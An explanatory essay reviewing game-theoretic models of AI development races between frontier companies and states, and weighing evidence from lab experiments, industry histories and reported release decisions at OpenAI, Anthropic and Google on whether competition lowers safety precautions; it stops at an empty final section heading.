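# Do AI developers and states behave as race models predict? The evidence

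## What do race models predict about developers and states?

A race model is a formal model in which rivals choose how fast and how carefully to develop a technology, with a reward for whoever finishes first. Economists built early versions around 1980 to study companies competing for a patent. Researchers later adapted them to artificial intelligence, where the goal is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do most intellectual work as well as people can, or superintelligence, which would far exceed them. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two such races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. The companies, called frontier developers, train AI models that are at or near the most capable of their time; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. The superpowers are the United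 States and China, the two players in Root (2026), *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*.

All of these models assume that developing AI carefully takes longer. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), building AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier than building safe AGI, and officials might come to tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of it if the alternative were to lag behind a rival. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model a company that divides a budget between speed and safety. Spending more on speed raises its chance of arriving first but leaves less for safety. Much of the theory would no longer apply if safety took no extra time or money, or if it helped sell products.

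### A race with a known lead

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the simplest AI race model, which later authors keep returning to. Each team has a capability and picks a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (no risk remains). Its score is capability minus safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The winner's safety level is the probability that the AI turns out well. If it doesn't, everyone suffers a disaster.

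A team values its own safe win at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's safe win at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At enmity 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at enmity 1 it finds a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and write Δ for the lead. Suppose the leader settles on safety level *s*. The follower can overtake only by going lower than the leader by more than Δ, so overtaking is worth a shade under *s* − Δ to it. If it stays behind, the leader's AI turns out well with probability *s* and the follower gets *s*(1 − *e*) on average. Overtaking pays when

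*s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing. Armstrong and colleagues report that this level is Δ/*e*, the lead divided by enmity, capped at 1.

With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the probability of disaster is 70%. Halving the enmity doubles the safety level to 0.6 and lowers the probability of disaster to 40%. (At a safety level of 0.6, the follower gets 0.3 whether it overtakes or not, so it has no reason to try.) With a lead of 0.1, the two safety levels fall to 0.1 and 0.2. The danger in this case comes from the leader, which lowers its safety level to deter a follower that never overtakes, so anyone looking only for changes of leader would miss the race.

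In this model, the risk of disaster depends on what teams know about capabilities. If each team knows only its own capability, its safety level rises with that capability. With two teams at full enmity, each sets its safety level at half its capability, so weaker teams take bigger risks and the size of the lead doesn't affect their choices. If no team knows any capability, including its own, all choose the same safety level. If capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 and enmity is 1, the formulas give two teams a 50% chance of disaster when no capabilities are known and 67% when all are public. For five teams, the chances are 80% and 83%. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that knowledge of capabilities is itself a hazard, though at low enmity public information can be safer than private.

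Nobody in this model can stop. Some team always builds the AI, and the teams choose only how carelessly.

### When rivals would rather stop

Public argument about AI often treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by racing whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither raced. The alternative is an assurance game, also called a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to stop if and only if it can trust the other to stop. A promise to stop is unlikely to hold without enforcement in a prisoner's dilemma, but in an assurance game the sides mainly need to be able to check on each other.

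*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, calculates when a race changes from a prisoner's dilemma to an assurance game. Let the payoff be *W* for winning, −*D* for disaster and 0 if nobody builds, and let *p* be the probability that whoever builds causes a disaster. Building while the rival holds back then has an expected payoff of (1 − *p*)*W* − *pD*. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when this payoff is positive and an assurance game when it is negative. The threshold is *p* = *W*/(*W* + *D*), which is 50% if disaster is as bad as winning is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is ninety-nine times as bad.

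Enmity, which mattered so much in the previous model, does not affect the switch between games. The switch depends on what a side does once its rival has stopped, and a rival that has stopped cannot win. Enmity still determines how much misplaced trust would hurt. The relevant *p* is perceived risk, meaning the probability of disaster that a competitor itself believes in. Two rivals with different beliefs can therefore be in different games, with one waiting for assurance while the other is intent on winning.

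In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint about states, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) derive four situations from one model. Each state either pauses, which carries no risk of catastrophe, or races, which carries a 15% risk. When the two states are nearly level and fear losing more than they fear catastrophe, both race. This situation, called preemption, includes the prisoner's dilemma. When both fear catastrophe enough, both pause regardless. Two situations lie between these: trust, which is the assurance game, and subversion, in which the frontrunner pauses and the laggard takes the chance to race. Hostility does matter in this model, where a smaller advantage for the winner leaves more room for a stable pause.

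### Detection and trust

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too, and he said he thought so. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. Such remarks require no sacrifice from the speaker, but they describe an assurance game, and *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from them.

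Their model has two companies that advance at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. A company's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. The more advanced technology sets the hazard, the rate at which a disaster might arrive and end both companies' profits. The hazard disappears once both companies have stopped. Each company compares the hazard with the percentage by which a little more development would raise its profit. While the percentage gain is larger, the company continues whatever its rival does. Once the hazard is larger, the company prefers to stop, provided its rival stops too.

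If each company sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends, because whichever stops first knows that its rival will notice and follow. Competing companies may develop the technology further than a monopolist would, but only up to a definite limit.

If a company stops and its rival is slow to find out, the company's product stays frozen while the rival takes some of its profits, and the hazard remains. If the delay is long enough, neither company gains by being the only one to stop, so racing forever becomes self-enforcing. In the paper's worked example, which is an illustration and not an estimate, the average delay has to exceed 15 units of time for this to happen, while a continuing race meets disaster after one unit on average. On those numbers, slow detection alone would be a poor reason to continue such a dangerous race.

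Doubt about the rival is more harmful. Fudenberg and Koh let each company suspect that the other will never stop, and they find three ranges of trust. For an average delay of two units in the same example, their formulas give boundaries at roughly 9% and 17% confidence that the rival is rational.

- **Low trust.** Nobody ever stops, in any equilibrium (a set of choices from which no one gains by departing alone), and disaster is certain.
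- **Middle trust.** Two outcomes are both stable. Rational companies stop together at once, or they never stop, and which it is depends on what each expects of the other.
- **High trust.** Rational companies can no longer count on racing forever. The ceiling on the chance that two of them do so falls with the square of the odds that a rival is rational, so doubling the odds cuts it to a quarter.

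The borders are this low because the example assumes such a high hazard. Faster detection can at first make cooperation harder. A company that will soon learn whether its rival has stopped loses little by waiting to find out, and if both wait, neither stops. At about 8% confidence, a joint stop becomes impossible when the average delay falls below about 2.3 units, and becomes possible again only below about 0.6.

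A permanent stop is a strong assumption, since companies that slow down usually mean to speed up again. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets each company choose any speed and change it at any time, while safety research advances at its own steady pace. Disaster is possible only when the most capable AI is ahead of that research. If the danger from being ahead is low, racing is an equilibrium but lasting restraint is not. If the danger is moderate, both are equilibria. If it is high, all-out racing is no longer an equilibrium, but keeping pace with safety research is.

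In the cooperative outcome, the leader slows down, the follower goes at full speed until it catches up, and then both keep to the safe pace. An observer who sees a rival closing the gap therefore can't tell whether it is cooperating or exploiting the slowdown until it has caught up and the observer can see whether it then slows down too.

Fudenberg and Koh then assume that neither company can see the other's internal models until release. A company that breaks the slowdown can run at full speed unobserved for the whole lag. If the safe pace is half of full speed and the lag is six months, it gains three months' worth of full-speed development. Its rival can race once it finds out, but cannot go faster than full speed, so the lead lasts. A longer lag therefore makes a breach more attractive. When the hazard is low, restraint fails however short the lag is. At a middling hazard it survives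 only if the lag is short enough, and at a high enough hazard it can survive any lag. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators inside the companies to shorten the lag.

### Where the models contradict one another

The models disagree about whether openness reduces risk. In most of Armstrong and colleagues' cases, knowing more about rivals raises the risk. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find that public information is generally less risky than private information. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, seeing a rival's progress earlier helps, while in *Racing to Ruin*, learning sooner that a rival has stopped can help or hurt. The results differ partly because the models consider different kinds of information, such as how strong a rival is or whether it has stopped. Still, more caution after a new disclosure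 rule would fit some of these models and count against others.

Race models disagree about whether a competitor that falls behind will speed up or ease off. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan models the race to AGI as a preemption game, in which each state acts earlier than it otherwise would so that the other does not act first. He uses this to explain why the United States and China speed up investment even as they acknowledge that it could end in catastrophe. By that logic, a rival's advance should make everyone hurry, but the patent-race literature also describes discouraged laggards, who ease off because they no longer expect to win. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a laggard state does not use a risky technology unless it catches up, provided that the rivals are only moderately adversarial or the laggard is not very capable. In the subversion that Roussel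 and colleagues describe, the laggard races precisely because the leader is careful. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports laboratory behaviour closer to this. A trailing company's behaviour would therefore fit some race models whether it took more risks or gave up.

In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, more resources per company always bring AGI sooner, but whether they raise or lower the chance of disaster depends on whether the number of companies is above or below a critical number. Above it, companies race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good.

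Restraint is the hardest behavior to interpret. If one side holds back and the other exploits it, that fits a prisoner's dilemma, an assurance game with too little trust, or subversion. If both sides hold back, that counts against a prisoner's dilemma but fits an assurance game, or a risk so high that each side would have slowed down alone. Researchers can make some race model fit almost any outcome if they choose the levels of enmity, trust and perceived risk afterward, so they need to measure these separately from the behavior they are trying to explain. The table lists each prediction with an observation that would count against it.

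| Prediction | Models that support it | Observation that would count against it | Models that allow the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitors hurry after a rival's advance | Tan; preemption in patent races | Spending, training and releases keep to their earlier course, or had sped up before the advance | Patent races with discouraged laggards |
| Leaders choose lower safety levels when leads narrow | Armstrong and colleagues, capabilities public | Testing and precautions hold steady or grow as the gap closes | Armstrong and colleagues, capabilities private: own strength matters and the gap does not |
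| Laggards take more risk | Roussel and colleagues (subversion); Armstrong and colleagues, capabilities private | Trailing competitors are as careful as leaders, or more so | Stafford and colleagues, when rivals are moderately adversarial |
| Laggards lose heart and slow down | Patent races | Trailing competitors keep investing and releasing at the leaders' rate | Roussel and colleagues (subversion) |
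| Rivals exploit unilateral restraint | Prisoner's dilemma; Roussel and colleagues (subversion) | Rivals keep to their previous speed, or catch up and then slow down too | Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin*, with high trust |
| Rivals match restraint | Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin*, with high trust; Fudenberg and Koh, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, with high hazard | Rivals who can see the slowdown, and who believe the danger is high, carry on at full speed | Prisoner's dilemma; Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin*, with low trust |

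## How can a race be told apart from ordinary competition?

To show that one company hurried because of another, a researcher needs the date the rival's progress became known, a measure of the company's conduct before and after that date, and an account of what the company would have done otherwise. Nobody can observe the third, so every research design is largely a way of estimating it.

It can be hard to decide what date a study of rivals' responses should start from. According to Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI's release of ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, was itself a response to a rival. In mid-November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, heard rumors that Anthropic was working on a chatbot, and he told his staff to get one ready as quickly as possible. OpenAI officials had at one point considered launching a chat assistant in March 2023. Anthropic released its own chatbot,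 Claude, a few months after ChatGPT, so comparing launch dates alone would suggest that only Anthropic had responded to a rival.

### Research designs

An event study compares behavior or prices just after an event with what a researcher would have expected without it. The method suits share prices, which can move within minutes, before many other causes can affect them. But share prices reflect what investors believe, which may not match what developers are doing. Training and testing a model take months, so a study of how developers train and test must also cover months, and other rivals will have released models in that time. An event study also misses any reaction to news that leaked early, as the news of Anthropic's chatbot did.

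A comparison group helps separate the effect of a new rival from other causes. Suppose developers with a new rival cut the time between releases from six months to four, while developers without one cut it from six months to five. The estimated effect of the rival is then one month, because developers without a new rival also cut one month. This holds only if the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

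Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, used a related comparison to study structural biologists, who work out the shapes of proteins and compete to publish first. In their model, a scientist who keeps working improves the result but risks losing the credit to someone faster. The most promising projects attract the most competitors, so scientists should rush those most. The data fit this prediction, since scientists finished the promising structures sooner and did them less well. The pattern was weaker among scientists whose jobs made them less concerned with being first, which suggests that competition was at least part of the cause, though promising proteins might also be harder to do well.

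Frontier AI has no obvious comparison group, because the leading developers all watch one another. Projects inside a single company are not independent either. After Google released its Gemini 3 model in November 2025, Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI. Fortune (2025), citing a report of his internal memo, wrote that he was moving resources to ChatGPT and delaying other work, including advertising plans. Comparing ChatGPT with the delayed projects would exaggerate the effect of Google's launch, because the order that sped up ChatGPT also slowed those projects.

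Statistical models of the time to the next release estimate a company's chance of launching something in a given week or month, based on the time since its last launch, how fast the market is growing and whether a rival has just launched. Researchers have applied them to other products and can apply them to AI models. *Why Do Firms Behave Similarly?* (Asaba and Lieberman, 1999) used a similar approach for Japanese soft drinks, with monthly data on 48 manufacturers, mainly from 1985 to 1991. A company was more likely to introduce a drink if others had introduced the same kind in the previous six months. When the drink was new to the market, companies mostly followed the five largest manufacturers. In established categories, they followed companies that had come from the same industry as they had, such as beer or milk, and the largest manufacturers had no special influence.

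Asaba and Lieberman interpret the first pattern as learning from companies that seemed well informed, and the second as rivalry. A release-timing model can therefore show who follows whom and give some clue to why. But as Asaba and Lieberman acknowledge, it can't rule out that everyone responded to the same outside event.

Documents and testimony offer more direct evidence of motive, and they sometimes show what plan a company abandoned. Reuters' account of ChatGPT, which cites four people familiar with the matter, includes both. Three people also told Reuters that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, moved researchers to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, after he saw OpenAI's early success with them in 2024. But people misremember, sources may have their own reasons for talking, and a manager who wants to rally the staff may exaggerate the threat.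 It is also hard to estimate how many weeks an order to hurry saved.

Structural estimation is the most ambitious design. The researcher starts with a formal model and looks for the parameter values that reproduce the observed behavior. If the values are right, the researcher can remove a rival from the model and calculate what the remaining companies would have done.

However, many sets of parameter values may reproduce the same behavior. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021), a survey of this method, gives the example of the discount factor, the weight that a company puts on next period's profits relative to this period's. Without further assumptions, a standard model explains a company's choices equally well with any discount factor from 0, where the company ignores future profits, to just under 1, where it values them almost as much as present ones. Most researchers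 therefore assume a value, which is a large assumption to make about AI developers because their prize may be years away.

Another problem is that the same set of values can lead to several outcomes. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, when trust is in the middle range, two companies might both stop or might race forever, so a researcher who saw them racing could not conclude that they could never have both stopped. Applied studies also usually assume that companies predict their rivals correctly, but the survey cites evidence that companies often don't, especially in new markets.

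Studies of shops or restaurants can draw on hundreds or thousands of local markets. Frontier AI is more like hard drives or computer chips, where researchers have had only a single world market to study. They often fill the gaps with cost data or engineering estimates, but these may not be available for AI. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models the release of AI systems that affect cybersecurity. It uses published data on how quickly users install security patches, but AI capabilities can't be observed directly, so a language model playing a panel of five security experts estimated them from benchmark results. The paper's finding that a temporary capability gap works better than public release depends partly on those estimates.

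Laboratory experiments such as Fernández Domingos and Han's avoid many of these problems because the researchers set the payoffs and see every choice, but the participants are not running AI companies.

### Similar timing without a reaction

Rivals may speed up together because of a common shock, an event that affects them all at once, rather than because they are reacting to each other. For example, Japanese convenience stores changed their shelves in March and September, so soft drink manufacturers launched many drinks in those months. In AI, the shock could be a new method. Epoch AI, a research organization, combines many benchmarks into a single score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It found that the best score began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared and frontier developers turned more to reinforcement learning (training by trial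 and reward). A method that makes every developer faster will bring their releases forward even if none of them reacts to the others.

Races and ordinary competition aren't always easy to tell apart. Amodei moved researchers to reasoning models in reaction to OpenAI, but he may have been copying a method that worked, without particularly fearing that he would lose a race.

Governments can also change release dates. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Trump administration asked OpenAI in June 2026 to stagger access to GPT-5.6 because of security concerns. To outsiders, such a delay could look like unilateral restraint. If the government made the same request to several developers, they could appear to be matching one another's restraint.

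Plans made before an event are easily mistaken for reactions to it. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11, 2025, 23 days after Gemini 3. But Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*, reported that outside testers had already had the model for several weeks, which would mean that OpenAI finished it before the code red. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, said the company had been building it for many months. OpenAI works on several versions of its models at a time, as she explained in Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (2025), so it may well have one nearly ready whenever a rival launches. However, TechRadar's *OpenAI races Gemini 3 to the top with GPT‑5.2 drop this week* described a release that OpenAI had planned for later in December and then brought forward. Both accounts could be true, in which case Google's launch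 did not cause OpenAI to build the model and moved its release by 20 days at most.

The small number of frontier developers makes chance harder to rule out. Asaba and Lieberman studied 48 companies, but a study of frontier AI has only a handful, so one unusual launch could change its result. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who heads Arena, a company that ranks AI models, told Reuters that whenever Anthropic releases something, the bet will be that OpenAI follows soon, and vice versa. Such predictions may often come true by chance, since a company that released something every 30 days, regardless of what its rival did, would still follow nearly half of the rival's launches within two weeks.

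Secrecy, which Fudenberg and Koh include in their model in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, makes the dates even harder to establish. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in early 2022 but held it back for safety research. OpenAI heard rumors of the project that November, and Anthropic released Claude to the public in 2023. A study of OpenAI's reaction should use the date when OpenAI heard the rumors, but outsiders learned that date only much later.

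Researchers may also choose episodes because they look like races. The code red of December 2025 drew attention because it followed Google's success. But OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025) that the company had declared others, and described them as a way to focus staff on a single goal. Anyone who collected code reds from the news would find mostly those involving a rival, and might conclude that rivals cause them. It would be safer to start with a list of all major launches, including those that nobody seemed to answer.

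Companies also make public statements for effect. OpenAI had reasons to deny rushing out GPT-5.2, since a rushed release might suggest weakness or carelessness. According to VentureBeat, Max Schwarzer, who led the later stages of training, also said at the same press briefing as Simo that the company had long planned the release. Because both executives were repeating the company's position, his statement doesn't independently confirm Simo's. Announcements of future products are also unreliable evidence of plans. DT Next's *High-wire act* describes OpenAI employees who often learned of Altman's ideas from his social media posts and had a private chat, jokingly named "Making Sam's Tweets Reality," where they worked out how to build what he had announced.

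### Why companies in growing markets hurry

Ordinary competition also gives companies reasons to hurry. In a growing market, a late entrant loses sales and may find that customers have already settled on another product. Copying is also normal. *Why do firms imitate each other?* (Lieberman and Asaba, 2006) sorts the explanations into two groups. Companies may copy those they think know more, or copy so that no rival gets ahead.

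Japanese manufacturers of honey drinks hurried and copied one another although no drink would win the whole market and no disaster threatened. A small producer introduced the first honey drink in 1985, and it sold slowly until Suntory, a much larger company, launched a honey and lemon drink in 1986. In 1989, 28 companies introduced honey drinks, and sales grew by 500% in a year. In the United States, drink makers other than Coca-Cola and Pepsi copied one another far less. Asaba and Lieberman point to differences in how the drinks reached customers. For instance, Japanese manufacturers needed a wide range because they had their own vending machines to fill.

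Frequent launches, similar products and even a sudden acceleration are therefore weak evidence of a dangerous race. A dangerous race should also affect precautions. A developer would drop or shorten planned tests, and would cut more when a rival was close than when the rival was far behind, even if demand for the developer's products was the same. It might also respond to a rival's unreleased internal model, which would matter less to a company concerned only with this year's customers. If a rival's training run went wrong, a developer worried about losing the race could restore its precautions, while one chasing customers in a growing market would still have reason to hurry.

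None of this would prove that the prize was AGI. Companies can neglect safety to win ordinary customers, and competition might improve safety if customers value it.

Loss of quality is difficult to measure in any field, and a review of Hill and Stein's work in Jotwell, an online law journal, notes that this difficulty limits the usefulness of models of innovation races. Hill and Stein could measure it because the Protein Data Bank, a public archive, assigns objective quality measures to every structure. They estimated that improving the low-quality structures deposited since 1971 would cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) also uses data from structural biology to study what happens to scientists who lose a race to publish.

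Nothing comparable exists for frontier AI. When OpenAI released GPT-5.2, Simo said the company was improving on almost every dimension of safety. Even if she was right, a model can be safer than its predecessor and still less safe than it would have been with more weeks of work.

### When different motives lead to the same choice

Suppose that a researcher did establish that a developer had been hasty. The reason might still be impossible to recover from the choice alone.

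Take a developer that can be careful or hasty. If it is careful, it wins 40% of the time and there is no risk. If it is hasty, it wins 60% of the time, but each of its wins carries a probability *d* of disaster. A rival's win is always safe. With the payoffs from Armstrong and colleagues' model (1 for its own safe win, 1 − *e* for a rival's and 0 for a disaster), the averages are:

- Care: 0.4 + 0.6(1 − *e*) = 1 − 0.6*e*
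- Haste: 0.6(1 − *d*) + 0.4(1 − *e*) = 1 − 0.6*d* − 0.4*e*

Haste is better when 0.6*d* is less than 0.2*e*, or in other words when *d* is below *e*/3.

One developer might be very hostile to its rival, with an enmity of 0.9, and believe that a hasty win has a 24% chance of causing disaster. Another might hardly mind losing, with an enmity of 0.15, and put the risk at 4%. Both would choose haste, because each sees a risk below its own limit, which is 30% for the first developer and 5% for the second.

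More decisions of this kind would not help tell the two developers apart. If haste raises the chance of winning from *q* to *r*, a developer chooses it when *d*/*e*, the ratio of perceived risk to enmity, is less than (*r* − *q*)/*r*. Decisions made at different odds can therefore reveal this ratio, but not risk or enmity separately. Both developers have a ratio of about 0.27, so they would behave alike at any odds. But if new evidence convinced both that the risk was 10%, the hostile developer would remain hasty and the other would switch to care.

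Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, illustrates the same problem in economics with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and both get nothing if the other refuses. Experimenters had often interpreted an offer of half as fairness. Manski considers six types of proposer, who differ in whether they are selfish or fair and in which offers they expect the other player to accept. Four of the six types offer half, and two of those four are purely selfish.

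Manski's remedy is to ask people for their beliefs as probabilities and to combine the answers with what they do. He also urges researchers to measure how people revise their expectations after an unexpected shock. In AI, researchers would regularly ask a developer's decision-makers how probable they think a disaster is, so that some answers fell shortly before and after a rival's launch. If the company cut its testing while their answers stayed the same, a fall in perceived risk could not explain the cut. The answers would have to be confidential, or they would have the same weakness as other public statements.

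### Records that would help

Planned release dates would probably help most, provided the company recorded them before its rival's launch. A schedule from early November 2025 would show whether OpenAI brought GPT-5.2 forward, and by how many days. Researchers would also need schedules from quieter months, because release dates slip for many reasons and only a long record can show how much they usually move.

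A measure of safety budgets would need to include staff, computing power and time. Total spending could be misleading, since a fast-growing company can spend more on safety every year even as safety's share of its resources shrinks. The closest real-world measure of the safety level in a race model might be how many weeks a developer was willing to delay a release for safety work.

Internal testing logs would show which tests a company planned, when it ran them, what problems it found and whether it launched before finishing the tests. A developer that cuts testing from six weeks to three may have skipped half of it or sped it up through automation, and the logs could show which. Companies are unlikely to publish these logs while rivals could still use them, but the outside evaluators whom Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing inside companies could keep copies and release them later.

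## What do experiments and earlier technology races show?

While frontier developers keep their records private, laboratory games and older technology races offer some evidence of how competitors behave.

### A race between paid volunteers

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited volunteers online, paired them and asked each to act as a company in a technology race. Each round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5. The game had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one, so it lasted nine rounds on average. Whoever had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Each round also paid up to 2.4 points, and the unsafe choice always paid more than the safe one.

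Only the winner could suffer a setback, which wiped out their earnings from the game. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

In a nine-round game, two players who are always safe tie, and each earns 59 points. If one of them makes a single unsafe choice, that player wins with 110.4 points and, even in the 90% group, has only a 10% chance of losing them. If both are always unsafe, they tie again, and each keeps on average about 27 points in the 60% group and 7 in the 90% group. In the 10% group, each would keep 61 on average, slightly more than by playing safe, so those players faced no dilemma.

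Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered their main hypotheses, recording what they expected and how they would test it before collecting any data. They expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected each player's attitude to risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict unsafe choices. The data supported neither hypothesis. Among the 338 participants analyzed, both the 60% and 90% groups chose unsafe development 56% of the time from the second round on.

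The researchers added the 10% group later, after seeing that players were not behaving as their original model predicted. This group chose unsafe development 64% of the time, but 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. After adjusting for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the difference in unsafe choices between the groups is no longer statistically significant. Race models generally predict that competitors will take more care when they perceive more danger, and this experiment offers little support for that.

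### Copying a rival and falling behind

The finding in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development, came from an exploratory analysis in which Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns after the planned tests had failed. Such findings may well be right, but they need confirmation from a new experiment because anyone who checks enough patterns will find some by chance.

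Most clearly, players copied their opponents. In a simple version of the regression, an opponent's unsafe choice multiplied a player's odds of choosing unsafe development in the next round by about 2.4, which would raise a 50% chance to about 70%.

Some of this pattern may come from how players were paired rather than from players reacting to each other. If two reckless people are paired, each one's unsafe choices will tend to follow the other's even if neither is paying attention. The preregistered regression allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout. In that regression, when a player had just played safe in a level race, an unsafe choice by the opponent multiplied the player's odds of playing unsafe next by about 1.3, compared with 1.9 in the equivalent exploratory regression. The preregistered result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

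The evidence about falling behind is weaker still, and the estimated effect depends on what the players had just done. If both had played safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third, which would turn a 50% chance into 57%. This effect is only just significant in one version of the regression and not significant in another. After a player's own unsafe choice, the estimated effect is reversed, with players who were ahead slightly more likely to take another risk. The paper's title therefore overstates its results.

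A more basic limitation is that the experiment had no comparison group of players who developed the technology alone, so it cannot show that competition made anyone less careful. Unsafe development paid more in each round, which gave players a reason to choose it even without a rival.

The rules also gave trailing players little reason to avoid risk, since unsafe choices could hurt them only if they caught up. In a real race, a company might suffer from a disaster that its rival caused, so it would have a reason to want both to slow down. But the volunteers bore all the losses from their own setbacks, while most of the harm from a catastrophe caused by a company would fall on other people. Companies could therefore be more or less careful than the volunteers.

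### Do laggards work harder or give up?

Older experiments studied effort rather than risk. Zizzo (2002), in *Racing with uncertainty*, tested a well-known model of a multi-stage patent race. Tied players invested more as they neared the end, as the model predicts, but that may only reflect a general tendency to invest more after making progress. Most of the model's predictions about gaps were wrong. Leaders did not invest more than followers who were fairly close behind, and a widening gap did not leave the leader almost alone in the race.

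In a newer experiment, reported in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, Kassab and Xie (2025) gave some players a head start. They found that tied players made the most effort, leaders made less, and followers made the least. This fits patent-race theory, in which players who fall behind become discouraged.

These results need not conflict with a tendency to take risks when behind. Players in a patent race pay for effort upfront, and those who lose get nothing back. In Fernández Domingos and Han's game, an unsafe choice brought an immediate payoff and risked a loss only if the player won or tied. A trailing AI developer could likewise both cut its research budget and skip safety tests, so a fall in spending would not show that it had stopped racing. None of these games included a disaster that harmed both players.

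Evidence from the computer industry suggests that companies that fall behind in a technology race do not necessarily give up. In *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race*, Lerner (1997) found that disk drive manufacturers trailing the leader innovated more. One explanation is that a leader's new drive partly replaces sales of its own older drives, while a follower's new drive takes customers from other companies. The analysis also accounts for differences in technological opportunity and access to finance, and for companies entering and leaving the market.

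Lerner found a weaker effect among companies that made drives for their own use and in periods with many new entrants. Rivalry probably mattered less in both cases, which makes it more likely that rivalry was part of the cause. But the result is only about effort, and a laggard that innovates more may be just as careful as the leader. Disk drive makers also had repeated chances to regain the lead, which an AI developer might not have if the first AGI decided the race.

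### Drug companies and a shared cause

In *Racing To Invest?*, Cockburn and Henderson (1994) asked whether companies race when the first to succeed takes most of the reward. They used internal data on individual research programs at ten large pharmaceutical companies to compare what rivals spent on the same kinds of drug.

They found that one company's investment was only weakly related to its rivals' once they allowed for scientific advances that affected the whole industry. Companies that had appeared to be reacting to each other were largely reacting to the same opportunities, which fits the common-shock explanation. This is evidence against the prediction that competitors speed up when a rival advances, at least in drug research.

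Cockburn and Henderson disclose that four drug companies helped pay for the work. A larger obstacle to applying it to AI is that several companies can often profit from similar drugs, so coming second is not a disaster. Regulators also require safety trials before a drug goes on sale, so a company cannot win by skipping them.

### When scientists hurry, quality falls

Research on disk drives and drug budgets provides little evidence about precautions. The best field evidence on whether competitors trade quality for speed comes from Hill and Stein's study of structural biologists, which covers 20,434 protein structures, nearly all of them the first of their kind. To estimate how attractive each project looked at the start, Hill and Stein predicted how often others would cite the result, using features that scientists would have known then, such as the type of protein and how many papers already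 mentioned it.

They then compared projects at the 90th percentile of this ranking with projects at the 10th. The more promising projects were about 60% more likely to end in a race between two teams, though the chance was still only around 10%. Scientists also finished them more than two months sooner. The average project took about 21 months from collecting the data to submitting the structure. The more promising projects' structures scored about 0.7 standard deviations lower on a quality index that combines the sharpness of the data, how well the model fits the data and how many features of the model are physically unlikely.

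Hill and Stein also compared projects run by the same scientist, to check whether laboratories that pursue famous proteins are simply less careful. A quality gap of about half a standard deviation remained, but the difference in speed was no longer statistically significant. They are also cautious about the speed result because they measure time only from after a team has grown its protein crystals, which can take longer than all the later steps.

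Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment with scientists from several fields, randomly varying how much competition a hypothetical project faced. Those who expected more competition said they would work faster and run fewer quality checks, though people don't always do what they say they would. The difficulty of famous proteins might explain the pattern in the archive, but it cannot explain these answers, because the level of competition was random.

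The rewards for being first were not extreme. In a separate study, Hill and Stein found that teams that lost such races were only 2.6% less likely to publish. Competitors may therefore cut corners even when they don't expect the winner to take everything.

Of the field studies here, this one comes closest to testing whether competition lowers safety levels. It does not test whether a narrower lead lowers them further, because structural biologists usually cannot see how far along their rivals are. Hill and Stein also find that other teams eventually recovered most of the lost quality by solving the same structures again, at a typical cost of $120,000 each. An AI developer can fix many faults after release, but it could not repair a catastrophe this way.

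### Role-playing the race to AGI

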